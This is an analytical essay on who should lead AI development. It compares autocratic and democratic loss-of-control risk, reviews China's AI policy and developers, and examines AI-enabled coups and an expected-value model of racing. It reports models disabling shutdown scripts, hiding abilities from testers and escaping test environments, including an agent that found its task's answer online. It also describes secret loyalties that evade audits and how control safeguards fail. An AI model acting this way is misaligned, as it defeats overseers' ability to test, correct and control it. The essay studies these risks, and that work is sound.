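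Small distortions add up as a warning moves through a bureaucracy. If it has to get past four layers of officials, and each passes it on honestly 80 percent of the time, it reaches the top only 41 percent of the time. Independent critics provide a second route. If they had a 50 percent chance of finding the same problem and getting the ruler's attention through the press, the chance that the ruler hears about it would rise to about 70 percent. An autocracy closes this route when it silences journalists and scientists. And if the ruler hears the warning and dismisses it, no court or election can correct the mistake.

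The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 followed this pattern. The reactor's control rods had graphite sections that could briefly raise its power when the rods entered the core, the opposite of what an emergency shutdown should do. Soviet engineers saw the effect during tests at another plant in 1983. The designers promised changes but had not made them by 1986, and the operating instructions did not warn staff of the danger. On April 26, operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button with almost all the rods withdrawn, and the power surged. The Soviet government announced the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later.

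Warnings also get lost in democracies. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve had stuck open the same way at a similar American plant, and an engineer's advice to warn other operators never reached them. The clearest difference was how quickly an accurate account came out. A presidential commission reported the missed warning within about seven months of the accident, whereas international investigators did not correct the early Soviet account of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which blamed the operators, until 1992.

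Comparative research also suggests that autocracies handle disasters worse, though none of it concerns AI. Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) compared 73 countries and found that democracies suffered fewer deaths. Some of that advantage probably comes from better rescue and relief, which would be of little use against an AI that had already escaped. Fisman and Wang's *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017) is more relevant to hidden warnings. From 2004, China set its provinces ceilings for accidental deaths, and exceeding them hurt officials' chances of promotion. The number of provinces reporting deaths just above the ceiling dropped sharply, which suggests that officials adjusted the figures. A government that punished officials whenever a model failed a safety test might also get falsely reassuring results. Anthropic's old pause pledge created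 a milder form of the same incentive.

### Rulers who fear what they don't control

There are also reasons to expect an autocracy to be more careful. Its rulers stay in power by controlling armies, companies and the media, so they have good reason to distrust a machine that might act on its own. They can stop a project without persuading a legislature or shareholders, and companies cannot openly campaign against them.

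In early 2026, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or essential company data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw, and the phrase soon passed a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But local officials had already adopted the agent before central regulators acted. Ordering a halt to the country's most valuable AI project would also be much harder than telling civil servants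 to stop using a foreign program.

People can have a financial interest in speed even where there is no open lobbying. A legal scholar cited by Zhang and colleagues points out that the Chinese government invests in the AI industry, supplies it and buys from it, as well as regulating it. In 2026 the Chinese government was among the investors in a 50-billion-yuan funding round for the developer DeepSeek, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). An official who wanted to slow DeepSeek down might have to argue with colleagues who had put money into it.

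A ruler's fear can also make losing control of AI more likely. Dictators have to rely on generals and secret police who might turn on them. An AI that always seems to obey could look safer than either, so a frightened ruler might give it the powers that would be most dangerous to lose.

### What a secret race would change

Secrecy would weaken some of these differences, since it would shut out a democracy's journalists and independent researchers too. American nuclear history shows how much a democracy can hide. In 1949 the US government secretly released radioactive iodine from its plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, as part of an experiment, and people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. Commercial lobbying would also matter less in both kinds of state if the best models were not for sale.

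A democracy would keep some of its advantages. Its engineers could resign or complain to a cleared member of Congress with less fear of prison, and a new president could end the project. An autocrat could still halt everything with one order, but would need accurate information to know when to give it, and secrecy makes honest reporting even harder. The autocrat would also have to weigh the fear of uncontrolled AI against the fear that a rival was about to win.

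The reasons to expect higher risk from an autocracy therefore seem more durable than the reasons to expect lower risk, but they don't establish that autocracies are much riskier than democracies. A democracy that raced in secret under a president who dismissed the danger could easily be less safe than a cautious autocracy.

### China's rules and warnings

China is the only authoritarian state near the frontier, so its record is more informative than the average behaviour of autocracies. Its government has written about loss of control since 2024, but its binding rules deal mostly with other problems.

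| Document | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Providers of influential public services register their models and pass a security assessment before release |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Government plan | Lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI (2025) | Recommended standard | 31 risks, including harmful content, discrimination and unreliable service |
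| Revised Cybersecurity Law (2025) | Binding | Adds language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| Guidelines on AI agents (2026) | Official guidelines | Ask developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour; users keep the final decision |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated 2025 and 2026) | Guidance | Discusses loss of control directly |

To pass the compulsory assessment, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation mainly targets content and security harms, and they want it to require tests for catastrophic risks as well. Because the assessment is tied to public release, it would do little about a dangerous model that a company used only for its own research, which is where an intelligence explosion would probably start. Even so, Chinese officials already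 have legal power to check some models before the public can use them, which no US federal law gives American officials for frontier models.

China's official warnings have become more specific. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 framework said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

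China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in 2026. The framework warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people might be unable to predict or control the pace and direction of progress. It also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments into real systems. Western safety researchers worry about the same dangers. But the framework also calls innovation and development the first priority.

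Chinese officials may also mean something different by control. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But she doubts that this proves a concern with alignment, because "controllability" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. A leader with that view might use its lead for purposes other than reducing that risk.

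Chinese experts can nevertheless discuss the danger in public. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report with contributors from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, warns that science offers no rigorous guarantee that superintelligence would stay controllable. It urges caution until developers can show that such systems are safe. The report says it represents no country's position, so it is weak evidence of government policy, though it does suggest that the subject is not taboo. Critics might have less freedom to call a particular state project dangerous.

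### What Chinese developers do

Chinese companies have promised more than they have published. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, agreeing to test their models before release and throughout their use. Three Chinese developers were among the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three had done so, while 12 of the other 17 had. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results.

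The December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, an independent grading by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, suggests that nationality is only part of the explanation. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Three Chinese developers received grades in the D range, as did the American companies Meta and xAI. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it may underrate a developer that does careful safety work without disclosing it, though outsiders can't rely on work they haven't seen.

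Chinese developers have shown some signs of change in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that ByteDance has a new safety department and that Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the model's weights because of cybersecurity risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

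Open models seriously weaken the argument that an autocrat can order a halt. Beijing can tell a Chinese company to switch off its servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded around the world. TC260 itself warns that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy. Xi nevertheless restated China's commitment to open-source AI in July. One specialist in the DigiChina forum argues that he did so partly because popular Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. An escaped American model would also be difficult to recover, but the leading American developers don't normally release the weights of their best models.

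Government evaluations have focused more on how capable Chinese models are than on how well their developers control them. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One part measured whether the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A model that is worse at hacking would do less damage if it escaped, but this became less reassuring about three weeks later. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, which the company said had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a major cybersecurity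 benchmark.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Carelessness would matter most if China were trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear to be doing so. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not publicly talk or act as if they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States almost entirely created the story of such a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the work on the World Internet Conference report, so he knows the Chinese discussion well, though he may hear mostly from its more cooperative participants.

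Companies' displays at the Shanghai conference in July fit this view. Many Chinese companies seemed more interested in making AI cheaper to run than in building the most powerful models, Sixth Tone reported. Part of the reason is a shortage of chips. Premier Li Qiang had named insufficient computing power as a bottleneck a year earlier, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This figure compares two sites, not the two countries' total capacity.

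The shortage could both lower and raise the risk of losing control. Automated AI research needs a great deal of computing power, so an intelligence explosion in China would probably start later or move more slowly, giving people more time to notice problems. But safety tests need computing power too, and a company with too few chips may prefer to use them for training and serving customers. China could also hardly take a large lead without closing the gap or finding a way around it, so today's shortage is better evidence of whether China will lead than of how safe its leadership would be.

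The best evidence against Rendall and colleagues comes from Chinese companies' stated goals and chip purchases. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, and cite its chief executive's statement that AGI is now the company's primary objective. ETO reports that large Chinese technology companies are increasingly buying Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly instead of through intermediaries. Together with the state's investment in DeepSeek, this evidence looks like a determined effort to reach the frontier, whatever officials say about superintelligence.

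Beijing has also shown little interest in an American plan to slow down. After Amodei called for worldwide pacing in September, an analyst at the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). This is only limited evidence of a race, because even a government that took the danger seriously might refuse a pause on American terms that could leave it in second place.

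China could be trying hard to catch up without putting superintelligence above everything else. That would explain both the purchases and the public warnings. But its intentions could change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to race if the American claim that the two countries are racing becomes widely accepted. Secrecy is one of the signs they look for, so China's new export controls on AI deserve attention. Concordia AI, which analysed the controls in October, does not expect them to end the release of open weights.

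China's behavior while it is behind may also be a poor guide to how it would behave in the lead. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern when China's models lagged, and have become more attentive as those models approach the frontier. She leaves open whether the change goes beyond words. If it does, China might be more careful in the lead than it was two years ago.

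### Why incident counts mislead

American developers had the worse year in 2026, judging only by published incidents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate because the safeguards on American models made them refuse to help. Models from Anthropic and Meta also escaped from test environments. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune.

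The best-known Chinese case was milder. Kimi K3 used a gap in the configuration of a British government test environment to get out and go online, where it found the solution to its task on the code-sharing site GitHub. It did not enter any outside system without permission, according to Anadolu Agency's *Çinli yapay zeka modeli "Kimi K3", İngiltere hükümetinin test ortamından kaçmayı başardı* (2026). An American security company, Frontier Security, disclosed the incident and also said the model had insufficient cyber controls, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

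These numbers depend on how often companies disclose incidents. If American and Chinese developers each had 40 incidents in a year, but the Americans disclosed 20 and the Chinese two, China would look ten times safer. American companies also run more of the strongest models, which gives them more opportunities for serious incidents. The OECD's database of AI incidents, compiled from media reports, recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, but the World Internet Conference warns that changes in reporting could explain some of the increase. The Chinese-led report's passage on catastrophic risks cites incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic but none at a Chinese company.

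China's regulations already require incident reporting, so officials may know about AI failures that the public never hears of. That would be enough to stop a dangerous project if the reports were honest and someone senior acted on them. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but its standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, according to The Straits Times.

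A fairer comparison would give Chinese and American models the same tests for deceiving evaluators or resisting shutdown. Concordia AI already runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. According to headlines in *AI Safety in China*, it found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Tests like these can reveal a dangerous model, but they don't show whether an engineer in either country who found the problem would get anyone to stop.

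## What would stop the leader from seizing power?

A leader that kept its AI under control could still use it to seize power. In the past, anyone who tried to seize power had to persuade many people to help, and those people could refuse.

### Why rulers need other people

A military coup depends mostly on what soldiers expect one another to do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most join whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it can come true. A tenth of the army may be enough to carry out a coup, provided the rest don't realise how many of them are opposed.

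Keeping power requires the cooperation of more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with their rule. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. This requires judges, officials and legislators to go along with it. Davidson thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but executive coups less well.

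Dictators have a similar problem, because the generals who are best at winning wars are also best placed to overthrow them. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to appoint people for loyalty instead of talent and accept worse government.

AI could remove the need for many of these people. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations held back earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations. The effect could reach well beyond the army and the civil service. According to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, economies and states have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered,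 even if nobody had planned a coup.

### Three risk factors

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI much more capable than 2025 systems could help a small group seize power.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. This temptation is strongest for presidents and prime ministers because they already have a legal claim to obedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused, even if nobody was planning a coup when the military bought them. Military officials could misuse automated units in the same way if the units obeyed them without question.

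The second is AI with a hidden loyalty, which appears to serve everyone but secretly works for one person. This danger is greatest with the chief executive of an AI company, who today would need skilled staff to build in such a loyalty. Some of them would probably notice or object. If AI did the research, the chief executive could order each generation of models to pass the loyalty on to the next, until models with that loyalty were working in government and the armed forces. A company could also gain political power without trying. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that governments might come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, which would give its owners power that nobody had voted to give them.

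The third danger is exclusive access to the most capable systems, which could help with political strategy, cyberattacks and weapons design. Company chiefs, heads of state and senior officers could demand it, for instance on grounds of national security. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, since someone with much better AI than everyone else could hide a loyalty that nobody else could find.

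This is a serious problem for the single-leader argument, because the large lead that gives the leader time for safety work also gives it exclusive access to the most capable AI, even within its own country. Forethought therefore considers a coup significantly more likely if one project is far ahead, though it thinks the risk would be serious even with several equal competitors.

A governing board, such as the one that might run an international project, could gain power by settling unclear cases in the AI's rules. Forethought points out that if developers trained the AI to accept the board's decisions, the board could stage a coup by interpreting the rules in its own favor. An army would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but an AI trained to defer completely to the board would accept a similar claim.

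### Whom should we fear most?

Amodei says he worries about those who have the most access to AI, start with the most political power or have a history of repression. In January 2026 he ranked the possible abusers in this order:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, which runs a surveillance state and is the most likely to overtake the United States in AI.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI, some of which are already losing their safeguards against abuse.
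3. Other non-democratic states with large data centres, which could seize the centres and run powerful models but could not develop better ones.
4. AI companies, which have the models and the expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei's ranking mostly measures how much currently prevents each actor from using AI against the public. American companies have the best access to frontier AI, yet they rank last, below states that don't build frontier models, so he must give political power more weight than access to AI. The ranking is weak evidence of motive. Amodei does not argue that Chinese officials want power more than chief executives do, and a history of repression shows what a government is able to do unchecked as well as what it wants.

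That ranking is sensible while the leading companies are close together, but a large lead could remove the constraint that puts companies last. Cotra (2026) warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if there is an intelligence explosion. A company years ahead of everyone, including its own government, might belong near the top. China's position partly reflects its chance of taking the lead. That chance matters for deciding whom to worry about now, but not for comparing how dangerous each actor would be if it were already leading.

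Amodei runs a company in the category he ranks as least dangerous, and he admits that this is awkward. A more independent estimate partly supports his ranking. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers want. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points, mainly because their own government can see them becoming too powerful and stop them.

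These figures rest largely on one person's intuition, and 8 out of 23 is still about a third of the risk. However, they do show a gap in Amodei's list. One of the two largest routes is a partnership between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, which would combine his second and fourth categories. The company would supply the AI, the head of government would supply the legal authority, and the government would have little reason to stop the company. Amodei does say elsewhere in the essay that the connection between companies and government needs limits.

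### Rules and contracts

Forethought proposes training AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or plant a hidden loyalty in an AI. But the law is often unclear when it matters most. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the other is acting illegally, and the AI would have to obey one of them. Developers could test models on thousands of such cases in advance, but they would miss some. Very cautious rules would also make AI less useful, which would give an ambitious leader a respectable excuse for dropping them.

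Contracts have one advantage over a government's internal rules in that the government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. Anthropic tested this when it refused to drop its two limits on military use. The Pentagon responded by giving the company supply-chain-risk labels. A judge blocked one of them in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

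So a company can refuse, but the government can buy from another. The limits would hold better if every capable supplier insisted on them, or if Anthropic were so far ahead that the Pentagon had no good alternative. In the second case, though, a private company would be deciding what the armed forces could do, and the government might well take over the company rather than accept that.

### Audits and shared access

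Auditors would look for hidden loyalties before a model reached government or the army. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that testing from the outside mostly missed a loyalty they had planted in small models, while checking the training data could find it. Auditors therefore need to see how a developer made its model, but a company chief with something to hide would have reason to refuse. Forethought proposes giving auditors the training data, the code and access to the model's internals.

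Even this might not be enough once the leader is far ahead. Only the leader would fully understand the latest techniques for hiding a loyalty in an AI. Only its own AI might be good enough to search for one, but that AI could have the same loyalty. If several projects were at a similar level, their AIs could check one another.

Sharing access to the leader's AI would keep other people's abilities closer to the leader's. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, early use of its Mythos model so they could strengthen their defences. The 2026 forum post *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* calls this a useful precedent, but objects that one private company decides who is trusted enough to defend themselves.

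Forethought argues that who gets access should depend on the type of AI ability. Political strategy tools should go to the public where possible, or at least to all the main parties. Weapons research should stay restricted but be overseen by several government bodies. Sharing the best models with legislators, auditors and a large number of employees probably suits the single-leader argument best, because it would preserve the lead unless someone leaked or stole the models. Sharing them with rival developers would shrink the lead, which defeats the purpose of having a single leader.

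### Several hands on the weapons

Forethought wants no one person to be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Different officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, or using a large group could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also suggests buying systems from several suppliers and fitting them with off-switches that don't depend on the AI's cooperation.

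Dividing control may protect less than it appears to. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a plotter could succeed with 10 percent of the systems if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis. If an army bought equally from ten suppliers, one compromised supplier would provide that 10 percent. The other systems would have to resist, but machines that decide for themselves when to intervene in politics are also dangerous. One answer is to keep enough human soldiers to resist instead. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave the human army to deal with any human uprising.

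The best safeguard differs from one leader to another, and a large lead weakens each of them in its own way:

| Leader | Most useful safeguard | What a large lead could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Several people must approve orders to military AI, and courts can veto them | It still works if the systems really wait for approval, but the leader could replace the people or use superior AI to hack the systems |
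| Company chief | Outsiders audit the models, training data and code | Auditors can no longer tell whether a model is clean, so the government has to rely on the company's word |
| Military official | Command is divided, and several suppliers build the weapons | Every supplier may use the same leading AI to design its weapons, so all of them could share one hidden flaw |
| Governing board | The AI's rules are public, and the AI ignores rulings made in bad faith | The board can retrain the AI unless someone outside it controls part of the process |
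| Authoritarian ruler | Other powerful people keep their own forces and their own AI | The ruler no longer needs those people and can remove them |

Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies, so the last row is the most speculative. Safeguards that depend on outsiders having equally good AI will generally fail early. Safeguards last longer if other people hold something physical, such as an off-switch or one of several keys needed to retrain a model. But they have to be in place before the lead becomes large, because afterwards the leader would have to agree to them.

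Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that some leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so even removable safeguards could prevent many attempts. This is a good reason to adopt the safeguards, but it gives us little reason to trust a particular leader with an enormous advantage, because that advantage would make seizing power easy.

### How hard would it be in practice?

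Sceptics think all this underestimates how much rulers would still depend on other people. Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, expects dictators who replace their officials with AI to become dependent on the engineers who run it. The engineers could delay a warning or alter what the ruler sees, and the ruler would not understand their work well enough to notice. Russia already makes concessions to keep such people. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription.

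Most autocracies also have to rent their AI from abroad. The United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to run half of its federal government's operations within two years, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate its flagship data centre. The US government could cut off access, as it showed with its export controls on Anthropic's models.

Officials can resist too. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. AI may also benefit citizens. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that it helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not prove permanent disempowerment.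 Anyone who predicts such disempowerment must also explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail.

These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover is close, but they apply less to a leader far ahead in AI. Such a leader would not rent its models from abroad. Its engineers would lose their leverage once AI could maintain and improve itself, and its officials could not resist an AI system that had already replaced them. Gunitsky assumes that AI will need human staff for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent researcher who expects otherwise.

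Physical bottlenecks may last longer. Forethought imagines a company whose AI designs and builds a private army, but the company would need factories, materials and electricity, which would give the government a chance to notice. The sceptics' case therefore applies more strongly to a company than to a head of state, who already commands an army and would only have to automate it.

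## How much extra risk is worth taking so that the right actor leads?

Anyone who trusts one possible leader more than the others has a reason to want that leader to hurry. But hurrying leaves less time for safety work, so it may raise the chance that nobody stays in control of the AI. Whether hurrying is worth that risk depends partly on how bad it would be if somebody else led.

### A worked example

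We can use illustrative scores of 1 for a future under the right leader, 0 for a loss of control, and v for a future under the wrong leader. The wrong leader would be almost as good as the right one if v were 0.9, and no better than a loss of control if v were 0.

Suppose that without hurrying, the risk of losing control is 10 percent, and the right actor leads with probability 0.6 if control holds. Hurrying raises the risk to 15 percent and the probability to 0.7. The expected scores are

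without hurrying: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v) = 0.54 + 0.36v

with hurrying: 0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3v) = 0.595 + 0.255v

and they are equal when v = 0.055 / 0.105, or about 0.52. Hurrying is the better choice below that value and the worse one above it. It makes a future under the wrong leader 10.5 percentage points less likely, but only 5.5 of those points go to the right leader. The other 5 go to loss of control.

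| v | Score without hurrying | Score with hurrying | Highest risk of losing control at which hurrying breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 34.5% |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 22.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 18.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 15.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 12.4% |

The last column assumes that hurrying still raises the right actor's chance of leading to 0.7. Someone who thinks the wrong leader would be three-quarters as good as the right one should accept at most 2.4 percentage points of extra risk. For someone who thinks the wrong leader would be as bad as losing control, the limit is almost 13 points.

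A negative v means that the wrong leader would be worse than losing control, which has strange consequences. At v = −1, hurrying scores 0.34 and not hurrying scores 0.18. Nearly a third of that advantage comes from making loss of control more likely, because an escaped AI would keep the wrong leader out. Below v = −1.5, even certain loss of control would be better than not hurrying.

The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies a negative v if it means preferring certain death to defeat, but only a low v if it means accepting a risk of death to avoid defeat.

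### Whose loss counts?

A government might set v much lower than the rest of humanity would. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, as bad as extinction. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Chinese dominance and loss of control are equally bad, the United States should build. But if the futures in which China builds it have an average value of 0.5, the two choices are equally good.

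During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite position about the risk that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity. Taken literally, his view puts v so close to 1 that no extra risk of extinction is acceptable.

Roussel and colleagues avoid treating defeat and extinction as equally bad. In their model a safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs C, which can be greater than 1. On the scale used here, that gives

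v = (1 − W + C) / (1 + C)

A government that got nothing from a rival's victory would have W = 1. Its v would still be 0.5 if losing control did as much harm as winning did good, and 0.75 if it did three times as much. So a government can think a rival's victory worthless and still have good reason not to hurry, if it thinks extinction would be much worse than getting nothing.

### Could a bad leader last forever?

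The main argument for a low v is that a dictatorship with very advanced AI might never end. The economist Bryan Caplan, in extracts from his work on totalitarianism published by Econlib (2005), points out that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

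Caplan's answer depends on succession, because a totalitarian state survives its founder only if the next ruler still believes in the system. As long as freer countries exist, the state must either let its future leaders learn from them, which weakens their commitment, or fall behind. Caplan therefore considers world government the main political danger, and any solution to the succession problem the main technological danger. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could bring about both by removing rivals and leaving an AI to carry out the founder's wishes indefinitely.

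The philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) gave another reason to doubt that people could overthrow such a regime. He argued that resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or hostile to him, but a communist government with the only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered the resistance. AI surveillance would make this threat less necessary, since the government could find the resisters itself.

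Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, according to Econlib (2008). He admitted that the estimate involved guesswork, and he made it long before today's AI. It also covers every route to such a government. The v in the example depends instead on the chance that the wrong leader's rule would become permanent once that leader was far ahead, and this chance could be much higher.

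Forethought's moral diversity argument for a coalition of democracies also suggests a low v. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone adds only about one more. On this view, most of what is lost under a dictatorship comes from having one person's values in charge, presumably because nobody else has the power to correct that person's moral mistakes.

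Counting factors of ten measures how many people have a say, which is only loosely connected with how good the future would be. The argument also applies to any sole ruler, since an American president or a company chief who controlled superintelligence alone would represent no more people than a foreign dictator. It therefore supports hurrying only if the favoured leader would share power.

### Reasons to expect something better

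*The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* describes a dispute between Russell and Hook over whether Soviet world rule would be worse than the end of humanity. Russell replied that the future might be far better than the past as long as people survived. His example was Genghis Khan and Kublai Khan, who ruled only a generation apart, though he thought Genghis horrible and Kublai admirable. He conceded that Hook could have cited plenty of examples on the other side, and that his own appeal to hope was not a logical argument. Kublai also inherited his empire from mortal predecessors. If AI solved the problem of succession, a better ruler might never replace a bad one.

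A better reason for optimism is that even bad rulers share many ordinary human values. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson notes that most people like happiness, games, love and friendship. He also thinks that many ruthless people behave badly because it helps them get ahead, so someone who already ruled the world and had everything they wanted would have less reason to mistreat others.

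Generosity would also cost such a ruler little. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, 1 percent of it would equal everything the world produces today. A ruler who kept 99 percent could still make everyone else as rich, on average, as they are now. But readers of the essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, doubted that abundance makes people generous. One observed that people in rich countries keep wanting more long after they have met their basic needs, and seldom share much with strangers.

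A ruler might also use the advantage to slow down and reflect. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* on Cold Takes, the researcher Holden Karnofsky says the best outcome would be a long period of worldwide coordination in which people decide together what they want from the future before doing anything irreversible. A single ruler could also postpone irreversible steps, but other people's conclusions would matter only if the ruler gave up power.

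### Autocratic or aggressive?

Much of the case for an American lead assumes that an autocracy in the lead would endanger the whole world. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an opinion piece answering Amodei, argues that this assumption confuses how a government treats its own people with how it treats other countries. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. The article instead compares how aggressive the two countries are and concludes that the United States is more so. Its evidence includes the Vietnam War, the wars after September 11, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threat to take Greenland by force.

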